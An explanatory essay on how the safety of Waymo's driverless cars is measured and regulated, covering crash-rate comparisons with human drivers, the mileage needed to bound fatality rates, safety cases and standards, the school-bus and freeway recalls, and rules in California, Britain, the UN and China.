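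The units also have to match. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, but a company's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Dividing the number of human crashes, rather than crashed vehicles, by the miles people drive would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are by the measure used for Waymo.

Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data don't record it. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more night driving than other cars, the comparison understates their advantage.

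### What independent researchers found

The most thorough independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raises the companies' crash counts.

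Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where there were too few miles to judge. The smaller difference in San Francisco is probably due more to incomplete police records of human crashes than to driving, an explanation Streetsblog USA (2026) also suggests. More than half of the recorded human crashes there involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes went unrecorded. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate.

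About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the injury rate. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

Waymo also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The age of human drivers' cars therefore explains little of the difference.

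These results don't extend to other companies. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Cruise had significantly more crashes per mile in San Francisco than human ride-hail drivers, over about 750,000 driverless miles. Most of Waymo's rivals publish little or no mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the rates, which lets it cover every company that reports to NHTSA. But a company with a reassuring mix could still have ten times as many crashes per mile as human drivers.

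### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are too rare for most companies' fleets to be compared directly with human drivers. As with lane closures, if no deaths occur in n miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 3/n. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

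They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* that Waymo's fleet now covers more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet could cover the same distance in about 16 months.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a fatality rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement slightly, to 294 million miles. But a half-year rate can differ from the full-year rate. The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, while NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.10 for the whole year, which would require 272 million miles.

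A single death raises the upper limit on the expected number of deaths from 3.00 to 4.74. If a fleet has caused k deaths, the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of k or fewer would be 5%. For one death, that means solving e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.05, where μ is the expected number of deaths.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 | Upper limit after 271 million miles (deaths per 100 million) |
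|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 294 million | 1.10 |
| 1 | 435 million | 465 million | 1.75 |
| 2 | 578 million | 617 million | 2.32 |
| 3 | 711 million | 760 million | 2.86 |

If a fleet had one death in 271 million miles, its observed death rate would be about a third of the human rate, but we still couldn't rule out that it was as dangerous as human drivers.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a significant comparison. Its category of serious crashes also covers fatal ones, so some of the three or so crashes in it may have killed someone.

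The national death rate is also the wrong measure. Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. That correction makes human drivers look safer and raises the mileage needed. But a fatal crash between two cars should count once for each car, as it would in Waymo's record, which raises the human rate again.

The IIHS figures allow a better comparison. On ordinary roads in Waymo's cities, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo could show with 95% confidence that its cars do better only if they had been in at most one fatal crash over that distance.

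Demonstrating a small safety improvement takes far more driving than demonstrating a large one. RAND's model requires 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% reduction in deaths, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). The paper argues that the bell-curve approximation used in such models is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

Large differences in crash rates can be detected sooner than small ones, which is why Waymo's record on serious injuries is persuasive. Its cars had three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Three crashes are statistically compatible with a true average of up to 7.75, but even that would be a reduction of about 87%.

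### New software and old miles

All these calculations depend on the risk staying constant while the miles accumulate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. The release that made its cars drive past stopped school buses went out in August 2025, after the cars had driven many miles with a good record. If the behaviour was new, Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, "safety on previous miles apparently was for different software".

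Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown fast. It uses tests before each release, rather than crash statistics, to decide whether new software is ready.

Waymo's published totals allow a rough check of its recent software. Its cars drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. Subtracting the March totals from the June totals gives about 27 injury crashes in that period, compared with about 161 expected from human drivers. The reduction was again a little over 80%, so the recent software seems to have been about as safe as earlier versions were on average.

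How much we can learn about a single software release depends on which crash outcome we measure. Suppose a release stays in use for six weeks and covers 24 million miles. At Waymo's usual rate, it would have about 16 injury crashes, so a release that doubled the risk would probably stand out. Having no serious crashes would be enough to show that it has them less often than human drivers do. But showing that it matches the national death rate would take well over a year without a death, and Waymo would have replaced the software several times by then.

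Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may also not apply to cities where Waymo hasn't yet driven. None of its five areas gets much snow, so even a perfect record there would reveal little about how its cars would handle a Minneapolis winter.

### Situations that the average hides

A low average crash rate can hide situations that the cars handle worse than people do. Suppose that one in every 1,000 human injury crashes happens near a school bus, and that Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers there. Their overall injury crash rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, and the reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

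Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers did. He is comparing violations, not injuries, but if he is even roughly right, this difference does not appear in the injury statistics.

Waymo's best-known failures barely affect its crash record. The school bus violations in its recall caused no collisions. The statistics exclude freeways, so they would not have included a crash in the closed lanes. They also exclude San Antonio, where floodwater swept a car into a creek, because it isn't one of the five areas they cover.

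More detailed crash categories can help, given enough data. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had crashes involving cyclists at 1.19 times the human rate, but there were only three such crashes, and the confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's more recent figures, with 9 injury crashes involving cyclists against 65 expected, suggest that the cars are much safer than human drivers around cyclists. Cyclists are common enough for this comparison, but measuring how the cars handle stopped school buses or police traffic breaks would take far more driving, or deliberate tests.

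A reader of Koopman's newsletter asked whether it would be worth having cars that were less safe in a few rare situations if they led to far fewer deaths and injuries overall. It probably would be if the only choice were between today's cars and today's human drivers. But a company can often keep most of the benefit while removing the danger, for example by keeping its cars away from school buses until it has fixed the fault.

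The human average also includes drunk, distracted and tired drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, with some overlap. If we exclude crashes involving alcohol and assume that drunk drivers account for few of the miles driven, the human death rate falls from 1.09 to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need about 466 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than sober drivers.

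The average crash rate for all human drivers is the right benchmark for asking whether autonomous vehicles would make roads safer, because the drunk drivers it includes are part of the traffic the cars might replace. A careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a stricter benchmark. But if half of all human injury crashes came from drivers who were drunk, distracted or tired, and the other drivers covered almost all the miles, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 64% lower than the rate for those other drivers.

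The total number of injuries also depends on how much people travel. Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could cancel out some of their benefit by adding traffic. At 18% of the human injury rate, Waymo's cars could drive about 5.5 miles for every human mile they replaced before injuries increased. If they replaced no human driving, every extra mile would add some risk. Waymo miscalculates this threshold when it says that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to outweigh the safety gain.

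### Faults that every car shares

Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but thousands of cars running identical software can misread the same junction on the same day. Seven Waymo cars entered the same kind of freeway closure in May 2026, and hundreds got stuck during the San Francisco power cut.

Shared faults undermine the mileage calculation, which treats each mile as a separate test. For example, two fleets could each cause an average of one death a year. The first has human drivers and causes between zero and two deaths in most years. The second runs identical software in every car, with a 1% chance each year of a hidden fault that kills 100 people before anyone can stop the cars. After five years, the software fleet has a 95% chance of having caused no deaths, however many miles it has driven. Its owner would need about 300 years without a death to rule out such a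 fault with 95% confidence.

That example is deliberately extreme. Most faults appear in a few cars first, as the school bus fault did, and the company can then respond faster than a road safety campaign could. Waymo halted freeway driving the day after the seven cars entered the closure. A company can also send a software update to every car in its fleet, whereas each new generation of human drivers has to learn about hazards such as black ice.

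The advantage depends on the company noticing the fault and fixing it properly. Koopman points out that a human who broke school bus laws dozens of times would probably lose their licence, and that cameras on Austin's buses caught only 2% of human offenders a second time. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its fleet drives as much as thousands of people and meets far more buses than any one driver. But Waymo had only one set of software to correct, and its cars were still illegally passing school buses after it deployed its fix.

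### From few crashes to understanding

Some people go further and treat the low crash rate as evidence that the cars understand the road. Waymo makes a cautious version of this argument when it says that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenging situations that humans face. The full argument runs like this:

1. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.
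2. A car can achieve this only by responding correctly to many difficult situations.
3. A car that responds correctly to those situations understands them.
4. So Waymo's cars understand the road.

The evidence for the lower injury rate is strong, at least on ordinary streets in the five areas.

Avoiding crashes depends only partly on skill in difficult situations. Many crashes happen because a driver is drunk, texting or asleep, and an automated car will avoid these without understanding anything unusual. Single-vehicle crashes, where Waymo's reduction is 97%, often have these causes. A car that keeps its distance and brakes within a fraction of a second will also seldom run into the car in front. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, although that figure is based on only two crashes.

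Collisions at junctions are better evidence of skill, and they account for nearly half of Waymo's total reduction in injury crashes. Usually one of the two drivers made the main mistake. A car that never made such mistakes but did nothing about other people's would avoid roughly half of these collisions. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer, so they must also have avoided many crashes that someone else was about to cause. In Waymo's simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided 82% of the collisions when it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's error.

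This suggests that the cars are good at anticipating or reacting to other drivers. Quick brakes and sensors that cover every direction could explain part of it, as could lower speeds or routes that avoid awkward turns. Crash totals can't separate these causes, because they don't show whether a car slowed down before another driver ran a red light or only afterwards.

Whether correct responses show understanding depends on what "understanding" means. Behavioural understanding means responding correctly in varied situations, and the crash record is evidence that the software has a good deal of it in ordinary city traffic. The record doesn't show how the software represents other road users, or whether it acts for the right reasons. A hypothetical model that braked for other cars' brake lights but ignored pedestrians would also have very few crashes on a busy street.

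## How safety is argued, checked and enforced

A company can't measure a new release's crash rate until its cars have driven many miles with it, so it needs other grounds for running them without a human driver. It usually sets these out in a safety case, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular job in particular conditions. Once the cars are on the road, the company has to keep checking that the argument still holds.

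*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that "acceptably safe" still allows for some risk, because some incidents are inevitable in unpredictable traffic. Most standards and regulations refer to the "absence of unreasonable risk", so somebody has to decide how much risk is unreasonable.

### A safety case for a closed lane

Suppose a company wants its cars to drive on freeways, where they might enter a closed lane. Its safety claim has to be precise enough that evidence could prove it false. For example, it might claim that its cars will enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed lanes they encounter at up to 65 mph in dry weather or light rain. The company then breaks this claim into smaller ones and supports each with its own evidence.

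| Smaller claim | Evidence | Incident that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff learn of planned closures and route cars around them | A comparison of road authorities' schedules with the cars' maps and routes | A car enters a closure that was on a published schedule |
| The software recognises other closures early enough to change lanes or stop | Track tests and simulations with varied cones, barrels, signs and police cars | A car drives between cones without having registered a closure |
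| The planner stays out of a closed lane even when the open lanes are busy | Closed-loop tests with merging lorries and fast traffic | A car registers the closure but enters anyway |
| A car that enters by mistake slows down and leaves | Tests that start inside a closure | A car carries on at normal speed |
| The company notices any entry and responds before it happens again | Records of how quickly staff reacted to earlier incidents | The company first learns of an entry from the police |

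"Early enough" also has to be defined as a distance. At 65 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 120 metres to stop. Tests in which the software doesn't recognise the cones until they are 60 metres away would therefore be evidence against the claim.

One entry wouldn't refute a claim about 1 in 1,000 closures, but it could refute one of the reasons for believing it. In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past signs for ramp closures that crews had planned in advance, which would have refuted the top row of this safety case. The seven cars that drove between cones in May would have refuted the second or third row. We can't tell which from NHTSA's recall report, because Waymo blamed the software's priorities "and/or" its failure to recognise the zone.

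An argument like this can also look stronger than it is if the safeguards it relies on tend to fail together. Suppose staff miss 1 in 20 closures and the software misses 1 in 100. If those misses were independent, the cars would enter 1 in 2,000 closures, well within the claimed limit. But the closures that staff miss are often improvised, such as a few flares and a police car after a crash, and the software is more likely to misread those. If the software misses 1 in 10 of the closures that staff miss, the cars enter 1 in 200 closures, five times the limit.

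Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with claims at the top and evidence at the bottom. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that the notation helps people find gaps in the reasoning but offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. For example, a box labelled "track tests" doesn't show how many layouts of cones the engineers tried.

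### What the standards require

The cars that drove between the cones may have had no broken parts. The main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways.

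Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They try to make the known hazardous ones safer and to find unknown ones. They also look for triggering conditions, the features of a scene that expose a weakness. For the May closure, the triggering condition might have been wide gaps between the cones, a lorry merging alongside, or both.

The standard requires a company to have criteria for acceptable risk, but the company chooses them. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that these criteria define what counts as unreasonable risk, so two companies could test identical cars, get identical results and reach opposite conclusions.

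UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases. Philip Koopman, the engineer who has criticised Waymo's handling of school buses, led the original drafting. The standard has a long list of topics that a safety case must either address or give a reason for omitting, including unusual road users, maintenance and the weaknesses of machine learning. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that would show after launch if a claim was false. It does not include a road test or set a pass mark.

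Two newer documents deal more directly with AI and automation. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the safety requirements for a trained network, the quality of its data, and the argument that the network meets those requirements. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing a whole automated driving system. A company with only 20 recordings of police traffic breaks would have to consider whether those were enough, but neither document specifies how many it would need. All these standards are voluntary in the United States unless a regulator or a contract requires them.

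### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

*Building a credible case for safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) describes Waymo's safety case as a formal explanation of how the company determines that a system is safe enough to drive without a human. The safety case covers the whole method, and Waymo also conducts a readiness review for each release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes this review in some detail. All nine authors worked for Waymo.

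The review uses twelve criteria. Six concern how the software is likely to drive:

- how well it avoids collisions that other road users are about to cause, compared with a model of an attentive human driver
- its predicted collision rate per million miles at each level of severity
- how often it stops, slows or gets stuck where it shouldn't
- how well it obeys the rules of the road
- how it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
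- how it handles rare situations that could cause serious injuries

The other six mostly concern the company's own work. They cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, whether the system meets its written requirements, how staff rank bugs, whether they resolve serious risks on time, and how they monitor cars in service.

The person responsible for each method writes a report on the release. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. The board can also limit the release to certain cities or weather, cap its mileage, or send it to a few cars first. A single incident has sometimes blocked a release. No formula combines the results of the twelve methods, because Favarò and colleagues think a fully numerical sum of such different risks isn't currently possible.

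Waymo doesn't publish the targets for these criteria in the paper. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum scores. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready. Both points are reasonable, but without the targets, outsiders can't tell whether a release passed easily or barely, or whether the targets were strict enough. The people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the tests, but they still work for Waymo.

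The paper appeared in 2025, shortly before the August release that made cars drive away from stopped school buses. The criterion on road rules, which requires minimum scores on groups of test scenarios, should have applied to that release. Waymo's tests may have included too few stopped school buses. Or they may have included plenty without producing the unusual combination that caused the fault, in which the software wrongly predicted that a bus was about to move and then tried to get out of its way.

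A gradual rollout, meant to catch what the tests miss, is weak protection against rare faults. Waymo knows of 12 citations over about seven weeks, or roughly 1.7 a week for the whole fleet. If a tenth of the cars had used the release for three weeks beforehand, the expected number of citations would have been about 0.5, with about a 60% chance of none.

Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, calls the school bus incidents "a collapse of Waymo's safety argument". He points out that Waymo missed the original fault in validation and then approved fixes that didn't stop the violations. He also disputes the explanation in the recall, which concerns cars that were stopping or had stopped for a bus and then drove on. He says many of the videos show cars that didn't visibly stop or even slow down. If he is right, those cars must have had a different fault.

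The school bus incidents refuted the part of Waymo's safety argument that matters most for new software, the claim that its process reliably finds serious faults before release and confirms that its fixes work. They did not refute the whole argument, because the evidence that Waymo's cars avoid collisions doesn't depend on how they treat school buses.

### When to withdraw the cars

When Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads at pick-up and drop-off times, the company "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to the district's police chief. NHTSA's Topka had also asked Waymo, in an email of 24 November 2025, whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to.

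Koopman asks how a company should decide whether to keep operating when it has proof that its software is breaking the law, and whether outsiders should have a say. By his own standard, a robotaxi should behave at least as safely as a careful and competent human would in the same situation. If it can't, the company should remove that situation from the operational design domain until it has a fix.

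Waymo had several ways to prevent its school-bus violations. Koopman suggests avoiding scheduled bus stops, putting safety drivers in the cars, or treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. Another option was the bus-tracking app that Austin's school district has had since 2016. These measures would have worked whatever the cause of the violations, a big advantage when engineers have already misdiagnosed a problem or found only part of it.

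The best objection to withdrawing Waymo's cars during school pick-up and drop-off times is that people would make many of the same trips with human drivers, who have more crashes. Suppose Austin's 200 or so Waymo cars would each drive 25 miles during those times, and human drivers replaced all 5,000 miles. At the average rates Waymo publishes, human drivers have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do, so withdrawing the cars would lead to one extra injury crash every 65 school days. The district counted 24 violations in roughly 80 school days, or about 20 in 65. On these figures, a full withdrawal would reduce injury crashes only if more than 1 in 20 violations hurt somebody.

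That makes the district's request look harmful, though a car that hits a child crossing to a bus would probably do more harm than the average injury crash. The calculation is much less favourable to Waymo if the company only has to avoid the buses, because sending cars down a different street would cause little disruption and replace few of their trips with human driving.

When a reader raised overall safety, Koopman predicted that people will judge robotaxis incident by incident. His reason is that "this is what society will demand in practice", not that it is optimal. He may be right about the public, but his prediction doesn't show that regulators should ignore the overall number of injuries.

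Waymo has been quicker to withdraw its cars elsewhere. It halted freeway driving the day after the seven cars entered the closed lanes, even though nobody was hurt. The reason for the difference could be commercial, since avoiding freeways makes trips slower, whereas stopping at school times would remove the service when many people travel to work. A company could avoid suspicion of commercial motives by publishing in advance how many violations would lead it to withdraw its cars.

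### How outsiders can know that a fault is fixed

In the school-bus recall report published by NHTSA, Waymo says it deployed the fix after "successful validation" but doesn't describe the tests or give their results. Koopman argues that people now have good reason to doubt such assurances, and that school districts should be able to watch the next round of tests.

Watching a company's test would help, but the company can tune its software to a test it knows about. It would be better if an independent tester chose the layouts, including some the company hasn't seen, and published the results. Waymo could also publish how many stopped school buses its cars met before and after the update, and how many they passed illegally. If the cars had been illegally passing 1 in 100, about 300 encounters in a row without a violation would be good evidence of an improvement, though not proof that the problem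 was gone.

### Penalty points for software

Human drivers who repeatedly pass stopped school buses can collect enough penalty points to lose their licences. Koopman proposes a similar system for self-driving software, in which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to withdraw its cars or keep them out of the situation they mishandle.

Koopman's case rests partly on a rough comparison. Austin's 24 violations came from about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 for every 100 cars. Human drivers received more than 7,000 violation notices in an area with about 700,000 residents, or one for every 100 people. But a Waymo car covers around 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as much as a typical American driver. Per mile, Waymo's rate would be about three times the human rate, not ten or more times, which still falls well short of the company's stated aim of doing better than humans.

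The same problem would affect a points system. If every violation earned a fixed number of points, a company with 4,000 cars would lose its permit long before a less safe company with 40. The regulator would have to adjust the points for mileage or, preferably, for how often the cars met the situation in which the violation occurred. If a new software release cleared the record, a company could remove its points with a trivial update, so it should have to supply evidence that the fault is gone.

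### Recalls of software that has already changed

The federal government doesn't approve driving software before companies use it. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA has long encouraged them to submit voluntary safety assessments but doesn't approve or comment on them, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington. The agency's main power is therefore the recall, which comes after something has gone wrong.

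| Hazard | Recall filed | Software fix finished | Restrictions in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 10 December 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None announced |
| Flooded roads | May 2026 | No final fix announced | Faster roads at risk of flooding |
| Closed freeway lanes (spring) | June 2026 | 29 June 2026 | Freeway driving |
| Police hand signals | 19 November 2026 | 6 November 2026 | None announced |
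| Closed freeway lanes (autumn) | 19 November 2026 | In development | Freeway driving |

In both the school bus and hand signal cases, Waymo had finished updating its cars before it filed the recall. This is better than leaving faulty software on the road during the paperwork, but it means the recall didn't cause the repair. The legal deadline for filing starts when the company itself decides that a defect affects safety. In the school bus case, Waymo approved an urgent fix on 30 October and decided on a recall 33 days later.

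The recall process still suits cars that people buy better than it suits robotaxis. In its letter about the flood recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA reminded Waymo to submit a draft letter to owners, although Waymo owns every car involved. NHTSA also required eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones, which is more useful.

Recalls do little to catch faults early, but they are valuable as a public record. Without them, outsiders wouldn't know that Waymo's cars had driven past school buses to avoid being in the way. Recalls also give NHTSA something definite to check later, as it is now doing with the school bus fix through a recall query.

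Federal crash reporting rules were still in force in May 2026, according to Covington, but they don't cover violations that cause no crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. The reports also depend on companies being candid. Cruise's first two reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

The NTSB's investigations are more thorough, but nobody has to follow its recommendations. Koopman lists six, dating back to 2015, for which the NTSB rated the federal response unacceptable.

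### California's permits

Under rules California adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. The rules set a minimum of 50,000 miles for ordinary cars at each testing stage, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

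The 100,000 miles are a basic entry requirement rather than proof of safety. A car with no injury crashes over that distance could still have a true injury-crash rate as high as 30 per million miles, about eight times Waymo's estimate for human drivers.

The safety case matters more. Covington reports that it must cover at least 14 areas and that the department will evaluate its substance, with outside technical help if necessary. Some companies objected that these requirements went beyond the industry's own definitions of a safety case, including the one in UL 4600, but the department disagreed. The department must find that a car poses no "unreasonable risk" before it allows a commercial service, but the rules don't define that term.

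Companies need a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days the cars operate. A routine software update may not be one of them, even though the one in August 2025 changed how the cars behaved around school buses.

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car commits a traffic violation, and the company has 72 hours to respond. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company and that keeping count of violations may be enough motivation. He cares more about what happens after a notice is issued. The emergency rules also took effect in July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Local officials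 can now order companies to clear an area, and the companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave.

The department can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving conditions without closing the service. It did this in November by banning Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Under the order, described in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), the company must convince the regulator before its cars return, which reverses the usual position after a recall. The new rules may change, since the Teamsters union has promised to challenge them and some politicians want to overturn them.

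### Britain, the UN and China

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter benchmark than the average driver. The act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, so a company couldn't excuse illegally passing school buses by pointing to a low injury rate. Regulators will be able to fine companies and suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots before then.

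Koopman's standard uses almost the same words but applies them to each situation. The British principle could allow a car that is excellent overall but handles some situations, such as flooded fords, worse than a careful driver would. Whether it does will depend largely on how officials interpret it.

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. In countries that apply it, carmakers need approval before selling such a system. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes the regulation's specific requirements, such as a minimum following distance, from general ones, such as causing no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A tester can measure the following distance and pass or fail the system, but showing that it meets the general requirement takes an argument, because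 no set of tests can include every foreseeable collision.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both UN Regulation 157 and the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles use human driving as their baseline. The EU ties the comparison to the conditions in which the system operates, but the UN regulation doesn't. This is a weakness because people have fewer crashes per mile on motorways than in cities, so a mediocre motorway system could look good compared with the human average for all roads. The UN has also developed a broader regulation for automated driving, which relies on a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. The United States doesn't take part in the UN approval system.

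China relies more on approval in advance. In December 2025, its industry ministry conditionally approved the country's first two Level 3 models, for particular roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Since 2021, the ministry has also barred carmakers from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval. That rule addresses a gap in the American system, where a company can change the driving software in thousands of cars overnight and explain the change later. But if approval is slow, the rule also delays urgent fixes.

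### Catching failures before the public does

Prior approval of updates would have let someone outside Waymo examine the August 2025 release. That reviewer would have found the school bus fault only by testing cars near buses that the software might expect to move, a situation Waymo's own engineers had apparently missed. The same difficulty would have applied to a British or Californian safety case.

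Waymo's own monitoring was better placed to find the fault. Waymo says its field monitoring identified the first known case in September and its engineers diagnosed the fault in October. Koopman believes the company acted only under public pressure, but the recall report doesn't give the exact day of the diagnosis, so we can't tell whether it came before the news coverage. Monitoring also found the Phoenix freeway entries quickly, since a Waymo committee began reviewing them the day after the last five occurred.

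Regulators could require companies to report serious violations within days, along with how many times their cars encountered the same situation. A rise in school bus violations could then prompt an outside investigation before a parent films one. California now requires some companies to report violations and mileage, depending on their permits.

These laws and standards mostly require evidence that a car behaves well and a credible argument that it will continue to do so. None specifically requires evidence that the car understands the road, but the argument often depends on why the car behaves well. If it avoids closed lanes in tests because the software responds to workers' orange jackets, those tests are no evidence that it will avoid a lane closed at 3 a.m. with no workers in sight.

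The search for triggering conditions under ISO 21448 comes closest to testing for causal understanding, because engineers must find which features make the software fail. A regulator could apply the same method to tests the car passes, requiring the company to change one feature of the lane closure at a time and report whether the car still stays out of the closed lane. This would not require access to the network's internal activity, and California's officials could ask for these results when they evaluate a safety case.
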